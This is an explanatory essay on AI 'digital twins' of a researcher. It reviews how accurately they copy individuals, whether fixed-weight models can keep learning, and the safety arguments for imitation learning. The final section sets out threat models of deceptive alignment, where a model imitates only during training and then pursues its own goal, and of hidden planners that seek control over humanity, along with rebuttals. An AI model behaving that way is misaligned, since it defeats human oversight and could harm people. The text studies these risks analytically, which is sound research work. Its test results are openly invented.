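Predicting the most common answer for everyone achieves 75% of test-retest agreement. Giving the model a two-hour interview about a person's life closes half the remaining gap, and adding the person's other survey answers closes more of it. For the smaller model, Park and colleagues combined fine-tuning with each person's interview and survey answers. The fine-tuned model matched 75.2% of answers with this information and 62.2% with only basic facts about each person.

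In the games, copies made from interviews and surveys were no more accurate than copies made from basic facts, with average errors of 0.29 and 0.27 respectively. The participants themselves had an average error of 0.21 when they repeated the games two weeks later. The copies' choices were also closer than real people's to the choices that earn the most money.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring by algorithm to luxury goods, and asked each person's copy the same questions. Many of the 164 outcomes had never been published, so the language model could not have read about them. Hannah's copy will also face unfamiliar questions, which makes this test closer to her situation.

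The copies scored 74.8%, using the same formula as before. The same language model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only 14 basic facts, such as age, income and political party. Random answers scored 62.9%. Giving the model the 500 or so answers from each participant thus raised its score by 1.4 percentage points over the generic model, and by only 0.2 points over the model given basic facts. If people's consistency on the new questions were 81.7%, as it was on the old ones, the copies would have closed about 17% of the gap between the generic model's score and that consistency. That assumption may be wrong, but the gap is unlikely to be small enough to mean that the copies did well.

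Copies probably did so much better for Park and colleagues because the interviews covered subjects related to the survey questions. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, and a person who talks about her life for two hours reveals a good deal about all of these. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, but the subjects are still related. Someone's answers to a personality test reveal much less about whether she would share a certain news article. The age of the model is a less likely reason, because Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and got no better results overall with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

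They also trained an ordinary statistical model on other participants' answers to each new question, which the copies never saw. Even with answers from 650 people, its predictions correlated with the real answers at less than 0.29, compared with an average of 0.20 for the copies. The background data may contain little information about the new answers, in which case a better language model couldn't predict them much better.

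Hannah's copy should have an easier task in this respect, because it trains on 1,700 of her reviews and then has to produce more reviews. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that copies predicted answers to a personality test almost as well from a small set of closely related answers as from everything known about the person. If the same holds for research, fifty more reviewed plans would improve Hannah's copy more than a long interview about her childhood.

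### Right on average, wrong about the individual

Peng and colleagues give an example of what their scores leave out. Two people of similar age and background rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only basic facts about them predicts 3 for both, while a copy given more information predicts 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, so they have the same accuracy, but only the second correctly distinguishes which person feels less in control.

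This difference shows up in the correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers, which Peng and colleagues calculated for each question. A correlation of 1 would mean that the copies' answers rose exactly in line with the people's, and 0 that there was no such relationship. The average was 0.20 for the full copies, 0.15 for those made from basic facts and 0.08 for the generic model. The detailed data therefore helped a little in telling people apart.

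The copies also resembled one another too closely, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a copy's answer was closer to the generic model's answer (0.175 of the scale away) than to the answer of the person it was supposed to copy (0.252 away). If Hannah's copy has the same fault, it will tend to move her unusual opinions towards what most reviewers would say.

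Wang, Hunt and colleagues distinguish matching averages from matching individuals more sharply. If the copies' answers are shuffled so that each person gets those of somebody else's copy, the averages and the apparent effect of an experiment stay the same, but the answers no longer contain any information about who said what. A study that checks only averages can't detect this.

On the question about gains and losses, the copies in *Twin-2K-500* reproduced the average effect, but their answers gave almost no information about which people preferred the risky option. Describing the options differently shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the copies' answers by 0.94. Among people who had read the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and the copy's was 0.003. On another task the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the twelve, but the copies' average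 effect was in the opposite direction to people's.

To see whether such copies could save any work, Wang, Hunt and colleagues considered a study that has recruited only 90% of the people it planned for. Could predictions from copies make up for the missing 10%? With unlimited predictions, the most that copies can reduce the variance of the result is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation within each group. The study therefore needs

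ρ² > 1 − 0.90, or ρ > 0.316

The best correlation was 0.26, so the copies could substitute for at most 6.7% of the participants. The copies never made up the shortfall at the studies' actual sample sizes in 500 simulated versions of each of the twelve tasks.

These copies used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and most of the tasks had no obvious connection with the information in the prompt. Wang, Hunt and colleagues therefore tried newer models on what American Democrats and Republicans believe about each other, a more favourable subject because knowing someone's party helps a great deal. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, but even so, no model could have reduced the variance by more than 6.9%. The models that came closest to the human averages were not the ones that best predicted individuals.

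If the director of Hannah's laboratory wants to know roughly how many of this year's 200 plans have a serious flaw, a model that is right on average is good enough, but it won't help a team that wants Hannah's opinion of one plan.

### Mistakes that copies fail to make

Copies also tend to be more rational and better informed than the people they imitate. In one classic experiment, people see a number that is too high or too low, which influences their estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. Zhang and Ma found that several models gave the correct answer, 54, for more than 90% of the people they were supposed to imitate. In another experiment, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, even though going without it is more dangerous. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for the copies.

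The copies in this study reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects found among the participants in *Twin-2K-500*, depending on the language model. Their accuracy ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0%, close to the original copies' 71.7%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in which human errors they reproduce.

This matters for copying the answers Hannah gives after five minutes, when she misses the leak in the arithmetic plan a quarter of the time. A copy trained on a lot of text about leaked test problems may never miss it, so her colleagues could not conclude from its answer that Hannah would have noticed the leak. Fine-tuning on her real replies, including the poor ones, should push the copy towards her errors more strongly than a prompt does.

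Peng and colleagues also tested whether experts could anticipate such failures. They asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for humans and for copies. The actual effect fell within the statistical margin around the experts' average prediction in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for copies. Knowing a person well may therefore not help much in predicting where their copy will fail.

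### People far from the average

A model's average error can be low even if it has learned nothing about how individuals differ. Suppose 100 people take a personality test scored from 1 to 5, and 80 score 3, ten score 1 and ten score 5. A model that predicts 3 for everyone is right about 80 people and off by two points for the other 20, so its average error is 0.4 points. By the formula in *Twin-2K-500*, the model is 90% accurate, even though its predictions don't show which people are unusual.

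Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked for this problem by scoring predictions for unusual people separately. They gave language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person would. For comparison, the models also filled it in without any posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more of a person's posts did not reliably help. Predictions were better for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, the predictions often stayed close to the middle or were good at only one end.

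The models in this study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old, and Facebook posts are weaker evidence of personality than a two-hour interview. But the scoring method applies to any copy. The plans where Hannah sees something other reviewers miss may be too few to affect an average.

### A test for Hannah's copy

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a lossy representation by design, and sets the goal of being close enough to be useful. Hannah's colleagues need to find out whether her copy is close enough for them. The survey studies are only a partial guide. *Identity from the Outside* points out that Park and colleagues' result concerns recorded questionnaire answers, and that nobody who knew the participants well judged the copies. The test below is a proposal that combines the useful parts of these studies, and its results are invented.

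The test starts with the 300 plans that Hannah's colleagues kept out of training. These plans should be unpublished, so that they are not already in the language model's training data. In the study by Peng and colleagues, some copies showed a well-known effect in its classic form but not in a new one, probably because the language model's training data described the classic experiment. Two months after her first reviews, Hannah reviews some of the plans again under the same conditions, without looking at her earlier answers.

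The copy, a generic model and a close colleague of Hannah's also review the 300 plans. The generic model is the same pretrained model with the same instructions, but without any of Hannah's answers. The colleague has worked with her for ten years and is asked to predict what she will say, whatever he thinks of the plan himself. If the copy does no better than the generic model, training it on her answers achieved nothing. If it does as well as the colleague, it predicts her judgement about as well as anyone who might stand in for her when she is away.

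Peers can then judge whether two written replies to the same plan agree, without knowing who wrote them. They say whether both replies give the same main explanation and would lead the team to take the same next step. One is always Hannah's first reply, and the other comes from the copy, the generic model, the colleague or Hannah herself two months later. Before the peers see them, an editor rewrites all the replies in the same plain style, so that the copy can't score higher just by using Hannah's favourite phrases. Unlike the participants in the Dennett study, the peers don't have to guess who wrote each reply. Any mistakes they make in comparing replies will also lower Hannah's agreement with herself, so the ceiling allows for them.

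The test also needs a separate score for plans on which Hannah disagrees with the consensus. Three other reviewers read every plan and each give their own explanation, and the consensus is the explanation that at least two of them name. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a consensus on all 300 plans and that Hannah's first reply differs from it on 60.

| Compared with Hannah's first reply | All 300 plans | 240 plans where she agreed with the consensus | 60 plans where she departed from it |
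|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 65% | 80% | 5% |
| Copy | 72% | 85% | 20% |
| Close colleague | 72% | 80% | 40% |
| Hannah, two months later | 80% | 85% | 60% |

*Invented results of the proposed test.*

Across all the plans, the copy does as well as the colleague and closes 47% of the gap between the generic model and Hannah. Much of this comes from the ordinary plans, on which it agrees with Hannah as often as she agrees with herself. On the 60 unusual plans, it closes only 27% of the gap and predicts her answers half as often as the colleague does. Her laboratory could reasonably use the copy for ordinary plans, but a team that suspects the usual explanation is wrong should ask the colleague or wait for Hannah.

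Hannah herself repeats only 60% of her unusual answers, because some were slips. Her colleagues chose these plans by looking at her first replies, so they inevitably included some where she was tired or had misread something. Comparing the copy's 20% with her 60% avoids penalizing the copy for failing to predict those slips.

A score based on 60 plans has a margin of error of about 10 to 12 percentage points, so the difference between the copy and the colleague is probably real, but a difference of five points could be due to chance. The test also takes a lot of work. At fifteen minutes a plan, the three reviewers and the colleague need 75 hours each. Hannah needs another 30 if she repeats the 60 unusual plans and a random 60 of the others, which brings the total to 330 hours before any peer compares two replies. Using only 100 plans would take about a third as long, but only around 20 of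 them would be unusual, and the margin of error on those would grow to about 20 points.

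## Whether a fixed copy can keep learning

Hannah will review plans differently in two years. Suppose several teams fool themselves in a way nobody has named yet. Over a dozen reviews, she works out what they have in common, and from then on she looks for it in every plan. The copy, trained on this month's answers, keeps reviewing plans as she did this month because it lacks the process that improved her answers.

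Continual learning is lasting change in what a person or system knows and can do as a result of its own work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large test of AI systems, describes it with the formula

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, usually called weights, and s for anything the system keeps outside them, such as notes. U is the procedure that uses new experience, e, to update both. Once Hannah's colleagues stop training the copy, θ stays the same, so anything it learns has to go into s. How much learning s can hold is a matter of dispute.

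### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI alignment and the brain, argued in March 2026 that a model can't learn how to learn continually by imitating a person who learns that way. His standard for continual learning is a program like AlphaZero, which has one rule for choosing moves and another for permanently changing its weights. It starts with random weights, becomes an expert and finds strategies that nobody showed it. Byrnes thinks human learning belongs to the same broad family. Over the years, Hannah's brain changes in an enormous number of steps, many building on earlier ones.

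The copy's weights also changed in many steps, but only during training. Hannah's brain learns by changing its connections. To reproduce her next two years, the copy would have to do the same learning with fixed weights, using only the temporary activity inside the network. Byrnes illustrates this with a model that learns to predict another program's moves while that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The model may well imitate the program at every stage it has seen. But if the program kept training for another ten million moves, it would find new strategies, and Byrnes expects that the imitator would not find them.

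An ideal imitator could search through all possible programs, find the learning algorithm behind the moves it imitates, and run it. Real training searches only the possible weights of one network and finds only an approximation. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run those steps and change real weights, which means running the learning algorithm itself.

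He accepts that fixed weights can imitate a small amount of learning. A participant in the discussion gave the example of a small network that imitates a simple rule for choosing between slot machines. The rule uses only two numbers per machine, the number of times it has been tried and its average payout, so ten machines require twenty numbers. The network was trained on runs of 50 choices and reportedly kept learning until the 100th. A network's temporary activity can easily hold twenty numbers, but probably not two years of changes in Hannah's brain.

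### The linear algebra textbooks

The copy could also keep notes, which have room for far more than twenty numbers. Byrnes argues against notes with a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and develop the subject further.

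Byrnes predicts that a fixed copy can't keep learning. A typical sentence in a textbook connects one unfamiliar concept to another. To make sense of eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. It has to do all this in a limited number of layers before it produces the next word-piece. It can write down a partial result, but its weights haven't changed, so it reads that note with no more understanding than it brought to the textbook. A person with the same books would need weeks or months, and her notes would make sense to her because she had changed in the meantime. She couldn't have followed them on the first day.

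His critics reply that a model can use notes to build on what it has already understood. Once it has worked out a helpful way to think of a matrix, it can write this down in words that its first layers process quickly, leaving the remaining layers for the next idea. The model also stores its internal activity for every word-piece it has read, and later steps use this store, so in practice adding to it may have much the same effect as changing the weights. Reinforcement learning could also improve the notes. A model rewarded only for solving later problems may learn to write explanations that suit it, to try several, and to detect when it hasn't understood one.

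Byrnes answers that a better note is only a better textbook, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to an unprepared model in a single pass through its layers. The store doesn't remove this limit, because each layer can use only what earlier layers computed about the preceding text, and the last layer's results still reach the first only as written words. The critic who had brought up the store agreed that current models would fail the test and became slightly less confident that a near-future model would pass, but still found it plausible.

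The disagreement is ultimately about how briefly someone can explain a new concept to a reader who lacks it. Many of Hannah's lessons can be stated briefly. The copy can immediately use "Ask whether the team chose the pass mark after seeing the scores", because it uses only concepts the copy already has. Byrnes's argument applies to lessons that need a concept nobody had when the copy was trained.

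People also disagree about how often research needs such concepts. The critics point out that statistics and machine learning are already well developed, and that researchers can do much useful work with existing ideas. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* likewise cautions that models may reach new insights even if they learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician would. Another participant remarked that ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to show that a fixed model couldn't do eight hours of programming, which includes getting to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do those eight hours without learning anything new. If so, a model's success at long tasks is not evidence that it learns, but a copy that never learns could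 still review most plans.

The language model talkie is the closest thing to a real version of the thought experiment. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it only on English text from before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), they showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. *Introducing talkie* describes the test, in which the model had 100 chances at each problem, and gives one successful example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by repeating the encoder's line with a minus sign in place of the plus.

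That is a real inference about something absent from its training, but a very short one. talkie can take in only 2,048 word-pieces at once, or a few pages, so a textbook would not have fit. A larger model of the same kind, with room for several books, would allow a much better test. That test would also need a control. talkie already has one, available on talkie-lm, the project's download page. The control is a model of the same design, trained on modern text with the same amount of computation.

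### An imitator with a learner inside

Byrnes has also debated this with Cole Wyeth, whose plan is to train a model to imitate a person and her adviser. The plan needs imitations that stay faithful for a long time. Wyeth agrees that a model with fixed weights and a prompt won't be enough, but he sees no reason in principle why imitation couldn't produce a system that learns. If Hannah learns, a good enough imitation of her has to learn the way she does.

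Byrnes asked what would change the weights of such a system after training. If a separate learning method did, the system would be only partly the product of imitation, and Wyeth's plan would have to assume that this method preserved the imitated person's aims. Wyeth answered that imitation would be the only objective. During training, the system would learn to update itself as the person does. When in use, it would carry out those updates, either on real weights or in a sufficiently rich internal state.

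Byrnes and Wyeth moved closer to agreement when Byrnes restated the idea. Suppose engineers write down a family of learning algorithms that includes human learning, with settings that distinguish one algorithm from another. Byrnes agreed that imitation could then, in principle, find the settings that match a particular person, and Wyeth accepted this description. Both therefore think the imitator has to contain a learning algorithm, but they still disagree about whether anyone can write down a suitable family and search it. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches for learning algorithms choose among options that can be specified in about 100 bits, far fewer than the code of a real learning algorithm requires.

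Byrnes also asked why, if such an imitation were possible, Wyeth wouldn't simply run a million copies of the person at a hundred times her speed and skip the rest of his plan. Wyeth answered that nobody has lived for a thousand years, so it isn't even clear what a faithful imitation would do over that time.

Byrnes complains that research on imitating learning programs often confuses learning how to learn with learning what the program knows. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to win a fight in a video game, and then wins it on their own second attempt, has learned how to win that fight, not how to work out a new one. To check whether an imitator has learned how to learn, researchers can stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best and see whether the imitator goes on to pass the level the teacher had reached by then. Hannah's colleagues could train a copy on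 her reviews up to the end of one year, give it everything she read and every result she saw the next year, and see whether its answers change as hers did.

### Whether current systems improve with experience

Several tests published in 2026 measure how experience affects the performance of language-model systems whose weights stay fixed. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents work through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind some data. The agents had 30 minutes for most problems. Each agent did every series twice, once keeping its files and conversation between problems and once starting each problem afresh.

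Experience gave the agents a head start. A quarter of the way through, agents with experience had best solutions that scored on average 24 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those of agents without it. By the deadline the difference was 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with a substantial gain, 7.6 points, while the other four finished within a point of their scores without experience. Experience mainly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner, or produce a better one. Qin and colleagues found no general improvement in how well the agents searched after that. The researchers made most of the comparisons only once, so small differences mean little.

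They also tested notes alone. Agents started every problem afresh but received cards recording their earlier findings, the evidence for them, and the conditions under which each might fail. Compared with cards from an unrelated series, relevant cards gave three of four agents a better first solution but slowed their search afterwards, and they did not reliably improve the final result. In one case, very specific cards kept an agent on an inferior type of forecasting model. Hannah's copy could make a similar mistake if it noted "the March result was a leak" and then suspected leaks everywhere.

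*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences in six fields. It took the gap between each system's score without experience and the maximum score, and measured how much of that gap the system closed. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt and no special memory, closed 25.4%. The same model closed 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself, and the most expensive memory system, which ran on another model, closed 8.6%.

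Two of their tasks resemble what Hannah's copy would face. In one, systems answered questions about a database whose tables and formats changed halfway through. They often stuck to early mistakes even though the feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the other, they had to learn from a series of medical studies in which other factors distorted the apparent effects. Experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to learn, but the systems learned almost nothing. They seemed to be misled by spurious correlations, which it is Hannah's job to spot.

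In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents do assignments from 89 professional roles. The assignments are arranged in ladders of five levels, each building on the one before. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders. A round of feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These scores mix learning with ability, because an agent that is already good at the work would also pass the levels.

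These results don't settle the argument about linear algebra, because the sequences are short and mostly reward remembering facts and methods. They do suggest that keeping notes would help a copy modestly, mostly by making it faster, but with a real risk that old lessons do harm.

### Writing experience into the weights

The alternative is to let experience change θ. An old difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on a new task gets much worse at earlier ones. Training can also make a network less able to learn later tasks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that both problems have shrunk, because large pretrained models forget much less than the small networks in early studies. Developers train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work otherwise. According to the post, the main weakness is that earlier learning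 speeds up a language model's later learning less than one would expect after so much training. People learn faster as they learn more, so a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster.

One of the methods it discusses, context distillation, moves information from the prompt into the weights. Suppose Hannah's colleagues have a page of her notes on the new kind of mistake. The copy reviews a few hundred plans with the notes in its prompt. They then train it to give the same replies without the notes, by minimising

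Σₓ KL( π₀(· | x, notes) ‖ π(· | x) )

where x is a plan, π₀ is the copy before this training, π the copy during it and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This resembles a round of amplification and distillation, with the notes as the help. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented a faster variant, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of additional weights for the first.

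These methods make permanent what the copy could already do with the notes in its context. If the copy misreads the notes, training stores the misreading in its weights. Byrnes counts a system that repeatedly trains on its own output as a continual learner, because its weights change, but he doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts this way.

What the copy learns also depends on where the training signal comes from. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has updated its model by reinforcement learning on users' sessions as often as every five hours. A model trained this way moves towards whatever behaviour earns a reward in those sessions, which may no longer be what any particular person would do.

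| How the copy changes | Source of the new information | What its answers move towards |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on Hannah's new reviews | Hannah | Her current judgement |
| Keeping its own notes, with fixed weights | Results and feedback, as the copy interprets them | The copy's own conclusions |
| Context distillation of those notes | The same notes | The same conclusions, without the notes |
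| Reinforcement learning on later experiments | Which explanations the experiments confirmed | Explanations that tend to be confirmed |

*Four ways to change Hannah's copy after its first training.*

### Keeping up with Hannah

Only the first method in the table keeps the model a copy of Hannah, and it always lags behind her. Suppose, for illustration, that she permanently changes her usual answer to 1% of plans each month. After a year without retraining, the copy would be out of date on about 11% of plans (1 − 0.99¹²). Retraining every three months would limit this to about 3%, provided that the new training data reflect her changes.

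Reviewing random plans may not be enough to update the copy. If Hannah reviews 100 each quarter, which takes 25 hours, only about three will involve an opinion she has changed, too few to outweigh the 1,700 old answers. It is more efficient for her to note each change of mind and then review a dozen plans chosen around it. Her colleagues also have to decide what to do with the old answers. Mixing them into the new training protects against forgetting, but some are answers she would no longer give. Dating every answer lets the copy learn that Hannah said one thing in 2026 and another in 2028, but not work out what she will say in 2030, because a date contains no information about what she will learn by then.

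They can measure the drift by asking her to review old plans again. In the invented test, she agreed with her own replies 80% of the time after two months, so 20% disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. If she agrees with two-year-old replies only 70% of the time, the other ten points are probably a real change of opinion. Chance alone could produce that difference with 100 plans, but it would be fairly clear with 300, which would take 75 hours to review.

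Hannah's answers may also become more like the copy's. If she reads its reply before writing her own, the two will agree more often even though the copy hasn't improved. And once it handles the ordinary plans, she no longer sees them, so she may miss the kind of repetition that taught her to recognise the new mistake. Her colleagues should keep sending her some ordinary plans to review without the copy's help.

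Suppose they choose the last method in the table, and reward the copy whenever a later experiment confirms its explanation. After a year it disagrees with Hannah more often than before, and in some of those cases it is right. That may make it a better reviewer, but it is now worse at predicting what Hannah would say. It may be giving the answers she would give if she had seen all the same experiments, but this is hard to check because nobody has recorded such answers. Her colleagues can test a small part of it by giving Hannah the evidence behind 20 of the disagreements and asking her again. If she now agrees with the copy on most of them, it may have learned roughly what she would have learned. If she doesn't, the copy has developed its own judgement, and her colleagues should no longer present its answers as hers.

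## Whether a copy of a trusted researcher can be trusted

Hannah's colleagues trust her. They have worked with her for years and would be astonished if she deliberately ruined an experiment. If the copy answers as she would, it seems to deserve the same trust.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would let humanity die out. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from a person, so the better the training works, the less likely this outcome becomes. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects an advanced imitator to end humanity has to argue carefully for every step.

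This is a low standard, because a copy can pose no threat to humanity and still mislead the arithmetic team. The argument also applies only to models that learn by imitation. Cohen and Hutter think long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible are a serious danger, and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. If Hannah's colleagues rewarded the copy whenever a later experiment confirmed its explanation, it would gradually move out of the safer group. Many released language models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so a copy built on one isn't a pure imitator either.

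### Six objections

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. The other four come from Christiano, the AI researcher David Krueger, the writer Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, who study AI alignment. Christiano and Branwen consider the problems they raise possible rather than likely.

| Objection | Raised by | What the copy would contain that Hannah doesn't |
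|---|---|---|
| Attention Director | Yudkowsky, 2008 | A part that decides what to compute next, and seeks control of the world to predict her better |
| Cartesian Demon | Christiano, 2016 | The hypothesis that other intelligent beings are broadcasting her answers |
| Simplicity of Optimality | Krueger, 2019 | A planner that pursues goals in the best possible way instead of her way |
| Deceptive Alignment | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A part with its own goal that imitates her only during training |
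| Character Destiny | Branwen, 2022 | The belief that its words belong to a story about a superintelligent AI |
| Rational Subroutine | Yudkowsky, 2023 | A planner that it needs for predicting her plans, and that starts to act for itself |

*The six objections, with Hannah in place of people in general.*

In each case, the copy answers like Hannah for a while and then stops doing so. A copy that followed her thinking step by step would contain none of these things. But training doesn't select for copies that think this way, so each objection needs its own answer.

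Christiano objects that a model has to consider many explanations of where Hannah's answers come from to predict her well. One is that intelligent beings elsewhere are sending out the answers, hoping that a predictor will adopt this explanation and later repeat a harmful "mistake" that they slip in. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick at random which world's data to send, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come from a random world of that kind, with no beings involved.

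Branwen's objection depends on a prompt that starts a story about a superintelligent AI. A model imitating a human author might continue the story until the AI rules the world. But the author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so the model would describe the AI's victory without giving a workable plan.

### A planner inside the predictor

Yudkowsky's earlier objection starts from the fact that a good predictor can't compute everything. When the copy reviews a plan with forty changes to a training program, some part of the copy may have to choose which changes to work through, with the goal of predicting Hannah accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and control over humanity would bring the most resources, so this part of the copy would try to get that control.

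Cohen and Hutter reply that anything that pursues a goal needs a model of what its choices cause. In the simplest model, a choice affects only the rest of the calculation, up to the prediction. In a more complicated one, the calculation runs on a computer on Earth, and a choice can affect the world through that computer. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that an unfinished calculation has no effect outside them. The planner therefore has no reason to adopt the complicated model or look for a way out of the machine.

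Cohen and Hutter argue that although a copy of Hannah has to know a lot about Earth, this knowledge doesn't make the complicated model easy to reach. A description of the world covers the choices the planner really makes, but to compare its options, the planner also needs to know what would follow from the choices it doesn't make. Linking those choices to their consequences requires an addition to the description, and this addition makes the model complicated.

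This argument is fairly convincing for a copy that trains only on recorded answers. With DAgger or repeated amplification, later training examples contain text that the copy or its predecessors wrote, so the training data does reflect the effects of their output. Pretraining data also includes a lot of text about how language models affect the world, which might make the extra connection easier to learn than Cohen and Hutter suppose. These points show only that the simpler model has less of an advantage, not that a planner of this kind would appear.

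Yudkowsky later objected that a model that can simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine only returns a plan. It might work out which emails and bank transfers would get computers manufactured, but no computers are made unless someone sends the emails. To predict that Hannah will suspect a team of tuning its test, the copy may have to work out how to tune one. It then uses the result to write her review.

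### When the ideal is simpler than the person

The rule "give the best explanation" is shorter than "give the explanation Hannah would give, including her oversights", and both rules fit the plans where her answer happens to be the best one. Krueger worries that a learner that prefers simple rules might learn to give the ideal answer instead of Hannah's, and that the ideal way to reach a goal often includes taking control of everything useful.

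Cohen and Hutter point out that the model has to fit all its data. A rule that gives human answers to most questions and ideal answers to a few would be cumbersome, and nobody could assemble a data set of only ideal actions, because people can't recognise them. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper succeeds. They think the objection uses "competence" to mean both ordinary good work, which makes the rule seem to fit the data, and ruthless optimisation, which makes it dangerous.

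Krueger had encountered a similar reply in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post about using many fast human imitations to prevent dangerous AI. He called the reply a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. He thought a neural network might learn in jumps, discovering planning before it learned the limits of human planning. In between, it could plan dangerously. If Hannah's copy trains on recorded answers and nobody uses it until training ends, this interval probably does little harm. It matters more if her colleagues stop training early or use each unfinished version.

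The survey copies sometimes gave better answers than the people they were meant to imitate. This is milder than Krueger's scenario, and it makes a copy less faithful but hardly a threat.

### Imitating only during training

Hubinger and his co-authors describe a model that has its own goal and has learned that it is in training, and that training will change its weights if it answers differently from the researcher. It therefore answers like the researcher until training ends, and then pursues its goal. During training, its loss would be the same as an honest imitator's.

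Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involve systems that learn from rewards, so the argument has to be adapted before it applies to imitators. Their first reply is that a hidden planner would need beliefs that prediction doesn't require. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its output affects how training adjusts its numbers, and that it will be used after training. A part that helps to predict Hannah's next word doesn't need beliefs about anything after the next adjustment.

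The second reply concerns how training adjusts the network's numbers. Some part of the network must compute what Hannah would say. During training, the hidden planner's only job is to approve that result, and, as Cohen and Hutter write, "A rock could do that." Training changes the numbers in whatever direction improves the predictions, so it would tend to replace the planner with a constant "yes" or turn its numbers to something useful. The planner couldn't prevent this, because it has only one safe choice, and a single choice can't control how thousands of numbers change.

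Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the planner and the imitation share parameters, training can't remove one without affecting the other. Cohen and Hutter still expect the planner to fade. They compare it to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If training continues on pictures alone, the network gets worse at recognising artists.

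For Hannah's copy, the second reply seems stronger than the first. Its base model's training data included text about training and deployment, so the model may already represent the facts that the hidden planner would need. If earlier reinforcement learning gave the base model a goal, fine-tuning on only 1,700 replies might not remove it.

### What a perfect copy inherits

None of the six objections applies to a copy that gives Hannah's answers to every question. Such a copy still has her faults, and these may do more harm in the copy than in her. Suppose three different reviewers each independently overlook a quarter of leaked test problems. All three miss the same leak 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the time. If the laboratory replaces them with three copies of Hannah, who also overlooks a quarter of leaks but always the same kinds, all three miss the same leak 25% of the time.

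Hannah's colleagues also know her only under ordinary conditions. She reviews a few plans a week, sleeps at night and has people to talk to. A copy that runs at a thousand times her speed would do almost three years of her thinking in a day, perhaps on questions unlike any she has faced. Machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai argued that we should expect human values to have similar weaknesses, and asked how to stop even well-aligned AIs from corrupting those values by accident. If Hannah's judgement would fail under some strange sequence of questions, a perfect copy's would too.

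In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a critic asked what an imitation would do if it realised that its childhood memories were made up. He also asked whether imitations in charge of other imitations might develop ambitions to reshape the world. The post's author replied that one should ask what the real people would do in that position. He thought imitations of well-adjusted people were unlikely to kill everyone, however bizarre their situation became, and that such worries were minor compared with the usual dangers of AI.

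He also proposed a safeguard. The model hands a question to the real people whenever it expects their answer to teach it more than some small amount ε, measured as in active learning. Otherwise it answers by itself, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the people's probabilities and the model's is then less than

ε / w

where w is the probability the model gives to the correct description of those people. With ε = 0.001 nats and w = 1%, the limit is 0.1 nats. That would still allow the model to give "yes" a probability of 60% when Hannah would say it 80% of the time. The author concedes that the expected gain can only be approximated in practice, and for a large neural network nobody knows w. Even if the safeguard works, it protects against the copy departing from Hannah, and does nothing about Hannah's own reaction to a strange question. She can at least sleep on it and ask a colleague.

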